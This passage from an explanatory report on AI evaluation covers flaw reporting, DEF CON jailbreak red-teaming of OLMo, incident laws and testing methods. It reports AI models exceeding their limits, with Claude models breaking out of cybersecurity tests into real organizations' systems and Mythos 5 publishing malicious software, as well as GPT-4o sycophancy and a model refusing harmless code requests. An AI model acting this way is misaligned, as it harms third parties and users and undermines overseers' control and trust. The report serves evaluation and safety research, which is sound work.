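Evaluators with this kind of access could, in principle, check the most important omissions, such as whether training had penalized a model's reasoning. They could also serve as the independent party described in STREAM. When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show them to such a party and include its statement in the card. The same arrangement would suit private test scenarios.

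Companies still decide whether to allow outside evaluations and who conducts them. The agreed scope of an evaluation matters as much as the right to publish the results, because an evaluator allowed to examine only cybersecurity can't report on how a model was rewarded for pleasing its users. A system card that names its outside evaluators should also list what they were allowed to see and what the company removed from their reports.

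## How are failures reported after release?

Users run into a system's failures every day, while outside evaluators see it only for a limited time and on agreed terms. Users' complaints can reveal a problem that nobody had planned to test for, as they did when ChatGPT became overfamiliar. But a single complaint rarely shows whether a failure is part of a pattern, so developers need a way to combine reports and check them.

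### Turning complaints into hypotheses

*Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) presents Deblinder, a program that helps developers find patterns in failure reports from ordinary users. The researchers tried the idea on a model that detects whether the person in a photo is wearing glasses, with more than 99% accuracy. They showed crowd workers photos the model had misclassified, asked why it might have failed, and collected 163 short answers, such as that the glasses had no rims.

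Deblinder extracts key phrases from these answers and uses word embeddings to place phrases with similar meanings near each other on a map. For example, "frames" appears near "rims" and away from "hat" and "helmet". Common phrases appear larger. A developer can open the reports that contain a phrase and group them under a hypothesis, such as that the model misses glasses with clear frames.

The reports alone can't confirm a hypothesis because they include only failures. The workers' explanations are also guesses. For example, the model may have failed on people with clear frames because they wore their glasses low on the face. To test a hypothesis, developers can use Deblinder to search for new photos that fit the description and see how often the model is right. They can also edit a photo, for example by darkening the frames, and see whether the model's answer changes.

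Ten machine learning practitioners used Deblinder in sessions of up to an hour. Seven suspected that the model failed on glasses with thin, clear or missing rims, five suspected dark or tinted lenses, and four suspected covered eyes. The overlap suggests that Deblinder helps people find the main themes in the reports, but those themes weren't necessarily the model's worst weaknesses.

A retraining test gives better evidence. Cabrera and colleagues added 673 photos based on the most common hypotheses to the training data and compared this with adding 644 ordinary photos of people with and without glasses. The targeted photos helped more at almost every training set size, although the benefit shrank as the rest of the training data grew.

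The study didn't test whether people would notice errors on their own, which is one of the hardest parts of real reporting. The crowd workers saw only photos that the researchers already knew the model had got wrong. Anyone can see that a model has missed a pair of glasses, but few people would spot a mistake in financial data or a court case invented by a chatbot.

### A flaw needs a stated expectation

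At DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, 495 people spent two days in August 2024 looking for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A second model, WildGuard, screened requests and replies for harm. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how a panel judged their 200 reports and paid $7,400 in rewards.

The organizers used an existing definition of a flaw as unexpected behavior outside the intent and scope of a model's design. But McGregor, Anoke and Judd (2024), in *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards*, pointed out that no language model could be flawed under this definition, because the models' cards didn't state any intent or scope. The 2018 outline for model cards included intended uses, but the cards for language models mostly gave benchmark scores. If a developer never said its model could do a job, someone reporting that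 the model failed at it has no claim to dispute.

So the organizers wrote a new card describing OLMo's intended uses. They claimed that it supported all common uses of a language model, a deliberately unachievable goal that gave participants plenty to disprove.

The panel asked whether the problem in each report was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether the behavior contradicted the model card. It sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because they contained only one prompt that had got past the safeguards. A model that correctly refuses 99% of harmful requests will still answer some of them, so one more example doesn't show that it is worse than its documentation implies. This differs from computer security, where a single way to break into a system is worth reporting.

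The rewards affected what people submitted. During the first day, the panel began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request), and they submitted so many that the panel stopped paying $50 for them that evening. The change frustrated one security engineer, but after several talks with the panel he built more systematic demonstrations and earned $2,350 in total.

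Another participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or made up. The card's broad claim seemed to cover legal advice, so the panel changed the card to exclude it. McGregor and colleagues expect the change to make such harm much less likely among responsible users. That may be optimistic, because the model stayed the same and the warning helps only people who read it.

The panel also found that the event's setup was more permissive than it had expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful exchange, the system prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, which didn't guarantee a refusal. Many of the reports therefore reflected how the organizers had connected the two models, which a model card for OLMo alone wouldn't have covered.

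A predictive model's output can be compared with a known answer, but for a generative system someone, usually the developer, has to write down what is expected. Developers therefore have an incentive to promise less, so that they have fewer flaws to answer for. McGregor and colleagues suggest listing both supported and excluded uses until the two lists cover most of what people are likely to do with the model. Readers could then notice if a common use was on neither list.

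### Standard forms, legal protection and sharing

Participants at DEF CON could ask the panel in person what a good report looked like, but elsewhere people who find a flaw often don't know whom to tell. In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed standard flaw reports, legal protection for researchers who test systems in good faith, and a shared way to send a report to every developer affected. Several developers may need the same report because some jailbreaks work on more than one company's models.

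A working tool now exists for the first and last of these proposals. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that only three allowed anonymous reports. One OpenAI form had 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI, had 53. Most systems asked only for the model's name or left further details to an open text box. Developers also need to know the model's version and how the person was using it, such as through a website or another company's product. The researchers found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors.

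Their own open-source form, FLARE-AI, requires six answers and has room for up to 30. It starts with three questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the form directs the person to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, the person can send one report to several developers, databases and security agencies at once.

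OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among those consulted on the form's design, and several organizations have committed to connecting their systems to it. Security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had already found, and some of the questions proved confusing. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

Researchers who test AI systems have legal protection only if the company being tested offers it. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. In January, HackerOne (2026), which runs programs that reward people for finding security bugs, announced a standard set of protections that companies can offer for good-faith AI testing. According to CyberScoop, these cover research on AI safety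 and unintended behavior as well as security.

### Flaw reports and incident reports

A flaw is a condition or behavior that could let a system violate a stated or implied policy, whether or not it has harmed anyone. An incident is an event that has caused harm, loss or a policy violation. The DEF CON report on legal advice described a flaw. Entries 541 and 623 in the public AI Incident Database describe incidents involving similar behavior, in which lawyers submitted court briefs that cited cases a language model had made up.

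Reporting to the database is voluntary, but recent laws in California and the EU make some reports compulsory. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers of frontier models and defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and this leads to death or injury
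- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, results in harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that companies use in hiring. According to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, the draft guidance defines a serious incident as one in which such a system causes or may cause death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of fundamental rights. The last category could include discrimination, which California's definition leaves out. The companies providing these systems must promptly notify national authorities, according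 to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

| | AI Incident Database | SB 53 | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone, anonymously if they wish | Frontier developers must; the public may | Providers of high-risk systems must |
| What | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities in any AI system | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents |
| To whom | The database | California's Office of Emergency Services | National market surveillance authorities |
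| How fast | No deadline | 15 days after discovery | Promptly |

If a frontier developer in California finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law's fines of up to $1 million also apply to large developers that fail to report an incident. The public can't request the reports under the state's public records law, but from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary each year.

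The EU's timetable is less clear. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date for Article 73. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says an amendment has since delayed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers three sections of Chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it may already apply in principle, even though most of the related duties don't yet.

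According to Digital Policy Alert, a separate EU rule requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents and the measures they take in response, and the Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025.

### A developer reports on itself

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to find a piece of data hidden on a fictional network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, across 6 of 141,006 runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

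Anthropic began the review on July 23, found the incidents the next day and notified the organizations on July 27. The two it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

In September, Anthropic published a longer account that corrected the first. It added a fourth incident, from a set of transcripts that the original search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

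Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it had described them as closer to an operational failure than to misaligned behavior, mainly because the models had often written that the systems they were attacking were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models acted recklessly and interpreted evidence selectively to justify carrying on. It was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

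The first account of an incident may therefore be wrong about the cause, even when the developer is trying to be open. Anthropic gave its new explanation more than six weeks after it found the incidents, while California's reporting deadline is 15 days, though the state lets developers amend their reports.

These incidents probably didn't meet California's definition, since Anthropic described no deaths, injuries or damage on a catastrophic scale and found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. The public learned of the incidents because Anthropic chose to publish them. Anthropic also gave METR access to the transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. Without such access, outsiders have only the company's account of its own models.

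### Why the number of reports isn't a failure rate

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures reported

Suppose people use chatbot A 10 million times and it fails once in 10,000 uses, while they use chatbot B 1 million times and it fails once in 1,000. Each fails 1,000 times. If users report 1% of the failures, each developer gets 10 reports, although B's failure rate is ten times as high. If B's developer adds a convenient button for reporting failures that raises the share to 5%, it will get 50 reports for the same 1,000 failures.

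The share of failures reported is usually unknown and can be close to zero. Neither of the organizations that Anthropic reached could have reported a break-in it hadn't noticed. At DEF CON, a $50 reward produced many jailbreaks without any change in the model. The total also depends on whether people count bad outputs or their underlying causes, since one weakness can produce millions of bad outputs.

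California's yearly summary will probably have the same limitation. The law requires the reporting form to include fields for the date, a short description, why the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, but not for how often people used the model.

Calculating a rate requires knowing the number of attempts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives that number for a separate set of tests, in which UK AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the true rate for that setup could plausibly be between 11% and 35%.

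In Anthropic's July review, the figure was 6 in 141,006, or about 0.004%. The two rates differ by a factor of about 5,000, but they measure different things because the larger pool included every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, even if it had no reason to attack a real system. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

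These figures don't measure how often the behavior would occur in ordinary use. Anthropic considers it unlikely there because users aren't asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Estimating the rate would require checking a known number of ordinary transcripts for the behavior, as OpenAI did when it counted mentions of goblins.

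## What does each approach find and miss on the same system?

The differences between the approaches are easiest to see on a single system. Take an invented example. An airline's customer-service assistant wrongly promises refunds in 20% of long conversations that mention a bereavement, and never in any others. These conversations make up 1% of the traffic, so the overall failure rate is 0.2%:

0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002

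If the assistant handles 100,000 conversations a month, it makes about 200 wrong promises. Nobody at the airline knows about them yet.

### Reading conversations at random

The airline could start by reading a random sample of 500 conversations. It would find one wrong promise on average, but would have about a 37% chance of finding none (0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

A clean sample of this size is weak evidence, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a way to calculate how weak. Suppose the airline wants to know whether the failure rate is 0.2% or half that. Finding no failures multiplies the odds in favor of the higher rate by

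((1 − 0.002) / (1 − 0.001))⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

If the two rates seemed equally likely beforehand, the higher one still has a 38% chance of being right. Lowering its odds to 1 to 10 would take about 2,300 clean conversations. If the airline knew to read only long conversations about bereavements, where the two possible rates are 20% and 10%, it would need only 20, less than 1% as many.

### Searching for a slice

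A slice finder could help the airline locate the problem, but only if someone has marked the conversations with wrong promises and the data records which ones mention a bereavement. Few companies are likely to have either kind of data. A judge model could mark the conversations, but someone would first have to tell it to check refund promises against the airline's policy.

Suppose the airline has both kinds of information for 10,000 conversations. The 100 long ones about bereavements contain all 20 wrong promises, so they stand out. They stand out much less if the marks cover every kind of mistake. If the assistant also makes other mistakes in 5% of all conversations, the slice contains about 24 of the 519 conversations with a mistake. SliceLine would leave the slice out at the weight of 0.95 that its developers mostly used, because its share of the errors is too small.

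### Simulating the customers

Behavior-based evaluation doesn't need past conversations. An evaluator describes the behavior as "promises a refund that the policy doesn't allow" and has a model play a bereaved customer in 200 long conversations. If the judge finds a wrong promise in 40 of them, the rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 26%.

This is a good estimate for these scenarios, but it doesn't show what share of real traffic is affected. To find that share, the evaluator has to multiply the estimate by the share of conversations that are long and mention a bereavement, which only the airline's logs can provide. An evaluator who guessed 3% when the true share was 1% would overestimate the number of wrong promises threefold.

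The evaluator also had to think of including bereavements. Neither 200 scenarios about lost luggage nor 200 short conversations about funerals would have revealed the problem.

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes SURF, an automated search that might help. SURF needs a description of the failure but not of what triggers it. It combines up to five attributes, such as "the query is in Russian", into a prompt and has a judge score the model's reply. It then makes more frequent use of the attributes from the worst cases, much like a slice finder that generates its own data. In one run, it found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless request for computer code, apparently because the request mentioned invoices and vouchers.

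The airline might discover the link to bereavement this way if it used attributes taken from its customers' messages. But SURF tests one prompt at a time, so it could easily miss a failure that occurs only in long conversations.

### Writing a test, a card and a complaint

Once someone suspects the problem, a behavioral test is an easy way to check that it stays fixed. The airline could save 50 long conversations about bereavements, each ending with a question about refunds, and expect the assistant to state the real policy every time. If the failure came back at its old rate of 20%, even 14 of these conversations would catch it about 96% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁴). Passing the test wouldn't rule out wrong promises about canceled weddings. Saved tests also accumulate, and one chatbot engineer told Cabrera and colleagues that their test set became so large that a limit of five failures made progress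 very hard.

Other companies that use the assistant can learn about the failure from a system card, but only after someone has found it. The card would be most useful if it included the failure rate for long conversations about bereavements, the policy and the judge's instructions. A card with only the aggregate metric could accurately state that the assistant handles refunds correctly in 99.8% of conversations, but readers would not learn about the failure.

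A customer's report can reveal the failure even if no one at the airline had thought of it. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes a real case much like the invented one. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days, but it linked to a page that gave the opposite rule.

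Moffatt had a screenshot of the reply, the dates, the web page that contradicted it and a record of the cost. In February 2023, almost three months after the conversation, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The tribunal later ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, rejecting its argument that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people.

This is strong evidence that the chatbot gave one customer wrong information, but it doesn't show how many others got the same answer. Still, Kaur points out that a single reproducible failure shows that a system can fail that way. Testing a sample and finding no failures doesn't rule out a rare one.

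Many failures never lead to a complaint. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of users' experiences with AI assistants, 11.5% of the examples contain an explicit complaint, while 39.7% contain an attempt by the user to recover from the problem. A developer could search conversations for such attempts, but this wouldn't find the refund promises. A customer who is pleased to be promised a refund sees no problem to recover from, and might even give the assistant a thumbs-up.

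### The approaches compared

| Approach | What it needs | What it produces | Who can run it | Does it find unforeseen failures? | How to check a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slice finder | Examples with marked errors, and attributes or embeddings | Groups with high error rates | Anyone with the data, usually the developer | Yes, if the data captures what the failures share | Measure the group again on new examples |
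| Behavioral test | A type of input and an expected output | A pass or fail, or a failure rate | Anyone who can use the system | Rarely | Read the failures and look for false alarms |
| Simulated scenarios | A description of the behavior, scenarios and a judge | A rate in those scenarios | Anyone who can use the system and pay for the runs | Sometimes, if the search is broad | Label a sample by hand, and try other auditors and scenarios |
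| Sample of real conversations | Logs, and a person or judge to read them | A rate in actual use | The developer, or outsiders with public chats | Yes, if the failure is common enough | Have a second person label some, and draw a new sample |
| Model card or system card | Results from other approaches | A record for users and buyers | Mostly the developer | No | Repeat the tests it describes |
| User's report | Someone who notices a failure and knows where to send it | One documented case | Anyone | Yes | Reproduce the failure, then look for similar cases |

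### Studies that used more than one approach

Nobody appears to have run all of these approaches on one real system, but some studies and company reports compare two or three.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. Before the release in April 2025, several kinds of evidence disagreed:

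- Tests on fixed datasets, including tests of behavior, generally looked good.
- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It relied on its measurements over testers' impressions, and within about two days of the full release, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. The testers' impressions were the vaguest evidence but turned out to be the most accurate. User ratings may have helped cause the problem, because the update included a new training reward based on them. This case doesn't show that testers' impressions are usually better than measurements, since companies rarely write about the times when testers worried over nothing.

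*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) reports a similar gap for a personalized research assistant. Real users were satisfied with 73% of what they judged. The researchers sorted the remaining complaints into nine common issues, such as reports with too little detail. Their automated metrics covered more than ten aspects of personalization but had detected none of these issues. Personalization also makes fixed tests less realistic. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang (2025) had 800 ChatGPT and Gemini users ask set questions from their own accounts, and found that the same question could get markedly different answers in different accounts.

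Two studies replaced simulated customers with real people, which is close to what the airline would need. Both used τ-bench, a standard test in which an AI agent handles requests such as changing a flight or returning an order. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with some.

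The simulated customers seem to have made the job easier. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. The models also tended to give all the relevant details at once. Someone booking a flight to a funeral may write short messages, skip the pleasantries and give details a few at a time, so the airline's 20% could be far off even if the judge made no mistakes.

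In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that tests with simulated customers underestimated an agent's success with real people on some tasks and overestimated it on others. They sorted 18 shopping tasks by how often an agent based on GPT-4o had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. With people in the US, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Selection probably explains part of the first gap, because the success rate on tasks chosen for having no successes could only stay the same or rise when they were run again.

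The reasons for failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers, but only 24.5% of those with people. A developer who relied on the simulation might spend too much time on the agent's mistakes and too little on helping it handle misunderstandings.

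Slicing the results by group also revealed a difference that a single success rate from simulated customers would have hidden. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues also compared people's opinions with τ-bench's automatic check that the right changes ended up in the database. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Both measures would probably miss the refund problem, because the customer leaves happy and a promise doesn't change the database.

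Results also differ between methods that search for the same kind of failure. When Repantis and colleagues ran SliceLine on Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to a benchmark of long documents, it returned a group of questions with a 93% error rate, compared with 51% overall. Their stricter check didn't confirm any of the patterns it tested. In a separate run on the same answers, one of 34 properties passed the first stage with a 36-percentage-point difference in error rates, but the difference was only 5 points on questions held back for checking. The airline should check a suspicious slice on new conversations before rewriting anything.

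Sheshadri and colleagues reported that adding Petri in AuditBench helped the investigator find some planted behaviors but made it worse at finding others. Williams and colleagues' comparison of simulated deployment with OpenAI's older tests gives a clearer ranking, at least for estimating rates. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than the older tests to the actual rate for six of nine kinds of prohibited content.

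### Could behavior-based evaluation replace the others?

An error is one kind of behavior, so in principle a judge can look for errors as well as other behaviors. A hand-written test is a scenario with a fixed script, and a slice is a set of scenarios with something in common. On this view, developers could replace the older tools with behavior-based evaluation and publish the rates in system cards.

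That procedure would also cover failures that the older tools tend to miss. Factual errors account for only 6.8% of the examples in *UXBench Pro*. Long-winded answers, misunderstood requests and incomplete tasks account for 63.8%, and few of these have a single correct answer to compare with. *BehaviorBox* compares two models instead of marking one as wrong, because it is much less clear what counts as incorrect in generated text. SURF can also partly replace slice finders, since it can search for the conditions behind a failure without a labeled dataset.

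For generative systems, this is a good reason not to rely on hand-written templates to find new problems. A model can vary the wording, the customer and the length of the conversation far more than a person using a template. A fixed test is still better for confirming a fix when the expected output is exact, because it's easy to repeat and doesn't need a judge, which could misread the answer.

The argument is much weaker for predictive models. A hospital with 10,000 X-rays and confirmed diagnoses already knows which predictions were wrong. Asking a judge model would add mistakes and cost money. The hospital would do better to search the known errors for groups of patients the model seems to get wrong more often, then test those groups on new X-rays.

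Even for a chatbot, behavior-based evaluation depends on people choosing what to measure. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but still had no pre-release test for it. Broad searches reduce this dependence, but Williams and colleagues treat their audit's success with calculator hacking as limited evidence, because calculator hacking was only one behavior and a fairly common one.

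Very rare failures are even harder to test for. Evaluators may want to know whether a system fails at a certain rate or at half that rate. Kaur calculates that if the higher rate is below about 1.4 failures in 100,000 prompts, even 100,000 clean results can't halve its odds relative to the lower one. For failures this rare, evaluators need scenarios that a safe system would handle well and an unsafe one would often fail, and writing those requires a good idea of what might go wrong.

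Test awareness can make the misbehavior rate measured in simulation too low, but the rate can also be too high. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which used Petri to follow up the UK AISI incident, points out that a model may misbehave more often if it thinks the systems it reaches are simulated. If both effects occur in the same set of transcripts, the rate alone doesn't show which is larger.

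These limits are a reason to use behavior-based evaluation alongside the other approaches, in an order that lets each cover gaps in another. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) does this on a small scale for AI code review tools. One benchmark tracks the tools in real use and flags changes in their performance. The other reruns them on a fixed set of 50 code changes, with issues chosen by experts, to confirm what happened. Both are needed because the fixed set is too small and too rarely updated to catch every change, and the live results can't be validated without a separate test.

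For the airline, the sequence might start with a complaint like Moffatt's. The airline could search its logs for similar conversations, then simulate customers with and without a bereavement, in short and long conversations, to find out what triggers the promise. After fixing the problem, it would keep the failed conversations as a permanent test.

The airline could also use the logs to estimate how common the problem is. Williams and colleagues suggest estimating rare failures by sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose the airline reads 200 long conversations about bereavements and finds 40 wrong promises. Such conversations are 1% of the traffic, so the problem affects an estimated 0.15% to 0.26% of all conversations. If the airline also reads 300 other conversations and finds no wrong promises, the failure rate among those could still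 be as high as about 1%. Undiscovered failures could therefore outnumber the known ones by about five to one. Even if it read 3,000 other conversations and found no wrong promises, the rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, or up to 100 wrong promises a month, so the airline would still need an easy way for customers to report them.
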